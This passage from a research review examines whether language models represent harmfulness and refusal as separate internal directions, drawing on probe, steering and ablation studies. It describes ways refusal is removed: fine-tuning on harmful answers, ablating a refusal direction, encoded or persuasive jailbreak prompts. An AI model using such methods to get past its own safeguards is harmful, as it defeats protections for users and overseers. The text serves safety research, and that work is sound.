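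Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model and grouped harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal. In the group with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6, nine of the ten answers began by refusing and then gave harmful content. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that phrase matching is also less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses a list of ten phrases, citing Zhao and colleagues, among others, as precedent.

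One experiment in the original paper avoids several of these problems. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models then began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The refusal labels changed while the text and its source stayed the same, so the harmfulness score can't simply be a measure of refusal. It could still be partly a measure of style, because the style of the prompts didn't change either.

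### Later evidence for a separation

Several teams have since found a similar separation in other models. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the two directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues and report the same overall structure in five model families. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell sharply in later layers, so an average across layers can hide the layers where harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart. They also labeled prompts by source, using 300 from AdvBench and 300 from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the replication doesn't rule out differences in style between the collections as an explanation.

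They also used a better-controlled contrast for refusal. They recorded activations while a model wrote a refusal to a harmful prompt, and again while it wrote a harmful answer, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction. They averaged each set of activations and took the difference as a new refusal direction. This difference can't come from the source of the prompts. In late layers, the new direction was similar to the refusal direction from the template and nearly at right angles to the harmfulness directions.

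Chua and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks had a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal, some had the reverse, and some had weak signals for both. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that persuasive wording sometimes gave harmful prompts a negative harmfulness score. When a probe is tested on harmful prompts that the model accepted, the result can therefore depend on why the model accepted them.

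*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends the work to longer conversations. In most settings, directions from the end of the instruction separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions from the end of the template. The paper describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The harmfulness signal was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the refusal change grew steadily towards the later layers.

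A harmfulness probe might detect only alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that doesn't use attention, with a version of XSTest in which harmful and benign prompts had matching surface features. A probe that used only surface features had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, while a harmfulness probe on one component of the model reached 0.95. This is good evidence that the harmfulness probe detected more than vocabulary, at least in this model.

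### Evidence against a clean split

Joad and colleagues sorted prompts into the same four groups as in the invented example, using the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. They then computed directions between different pairs of groups, at a template token just before the answer in Gemma-2-9B. The choice of pair matters because the direction from refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts mixes two changes:

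(refused harmful − accepted harmless) = (refused harmful − accepted harmful) + (accepted harmful − accepted harmless)

Each term is the average activation of a group. The first bracket on the right compares groups that differ in refusal but have the same harmfulness label, and the second compares groups that differ in harmfulness but have the same refusal label. Comparing refused and accepted harmless prompts gives another direction in which only the refusal label changes.

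| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful − accepted harmless, from separate samples | 0.92 |
| Refused harmless − accepted harmless, from separate samples | 0.77 |
| Refused harmful − accepted harmless, and refused harmless − accepted harmless | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful − accepted harmful, and refused harmless − accepted harmless | 0.28 |

The third row shows that the usual "refusal direction" is only weakly related to the direction that separates refused harmless prompts from accepted ones. Noise doesn't explain the low figure, since each direction was fairly stable across samples and correcting for the remaining noise would raise 0.10 only to about 0.12. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction tracks the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general refusal direction.

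The fourth row is evidence against the idea that activations near the end of the template simply encode refusal. Both directions compare refused prompts with accepted ones that have the same harmfulness label, so a single refusal feature should make them similar, but they are only weakly related (0.28). *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that the direction for refusals of harmless prompts diverges from the one for refusals of harmful prompts and takes more dimensions to describe. These results suggest that prompts labeled "refused" can produce quite different internal states. The results don't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who used other models and a different way of identifying refusals.

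The end of the template seems to carry information about harm too. When Joad and colleagues compared refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones, the directions computed from separate samples had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The same comparison among accepted prompts gave 0.88. Because the response was the same within each comparison, these stable differences must reflect harmfulness or something that accompanies it, such as topic. Zhao and colleagues' finding is therefore about which property dominates at each position, and doesn't mean that each position carries only one.

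*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a direction that separates refusing from complying and is distinct from harm. After an attack had stopped a model from refusing, adding the candidate direction to its activations restored refusal on at most 7% of harmful requests. Adding a harm direction did restore refusals, but not selectively. The paper concludes that refusal is not a separable linear feature. A probe using all the activations predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.85, about 0.12 higher than the best single direction, though the sample had only 70 items. Refusal may therefore be decodable even if no single direction represents it.

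### What interventions add

A disagreement test shows which label a probe follows. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations, as Lee and colleagues did when they subtracted a toxicity probe's vector. Reply inversion gives stronger evidence because the two explanations predict opposite answers, whereas many directions could make a model refuse more.

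However, intervening on the model doesn't correct for flaws in the labels used to build the direction. If the harmful prompts also differ from the harmless ones in style, the difference in means will include style, and adding it to the model's activations will change both properties. If the model then starts to answer that a harmless instruction could cause harm, either the harm component or the style component could be responsible. Comparing the result with that of a random direction of the same length could show that the effect isn't caused by disturbance alone, but it wouldn't separate harm from style, because a random direction contains almost none of either.

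The four groups of prompts allow a better test, in which a researcher computes one harmfulness direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that the model accepted, and another by comparing those it refused. Refusal is constant within each comparison, so it can't account for either direction. If both directions changed the model's judgement of harm in the same way, that would be good evidence that the judgement depends on something other than refusal. To rule out style as well, the harmful and harmless prompts would need to come from the same source, with similar wording and labels that people had checked.

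Similar effects don't prove that two directions represent the same thing. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues added to Gemma all increased refusals, but the reasons Gemma gave differed between directions. Recording only whether the model refused would have missed this difference.

Reblitz-Richardson studied what refusal depends on by swapping part of the activations between matched requests and measuring how much the model's response changed. In OLMo-3, swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger set of directions for moral content, but the larger set had more effect on the model's moral judgements. This suggests that refusal uses information about harm, even though the model represents harm and refusal separately. The test covered only 42 pairs of requests, and a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals use broader moral content.

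Some interventions don't need a labelled direction. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was limited to one pass, a probe for harm kept 96% of its above-chance accuracy, but the model kept only 16% of its normal refusal gap, a measure of its refusal behaviour. With two passes, the figures were about 100% and 78%. This difference between harm detection and refusal can't come from how a steering direction was built, because none was added. But cutting passes, like skipping a layer in *Aligned Probing*, changes much more than refusal, and the harm probe still needed labels.

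When a model stops refusing harmful requests written in an encoded form, it may no longer recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and fail to act on it. Fixing the first problem would require better safety data, while fixing the second would require a stronger link between recognition and refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes an attempt to tell the two apart by applying a probe to the encoded prompts. The researchers withdrew the result because they couldn't show that the probe still measured harmfulness on that kind of text.
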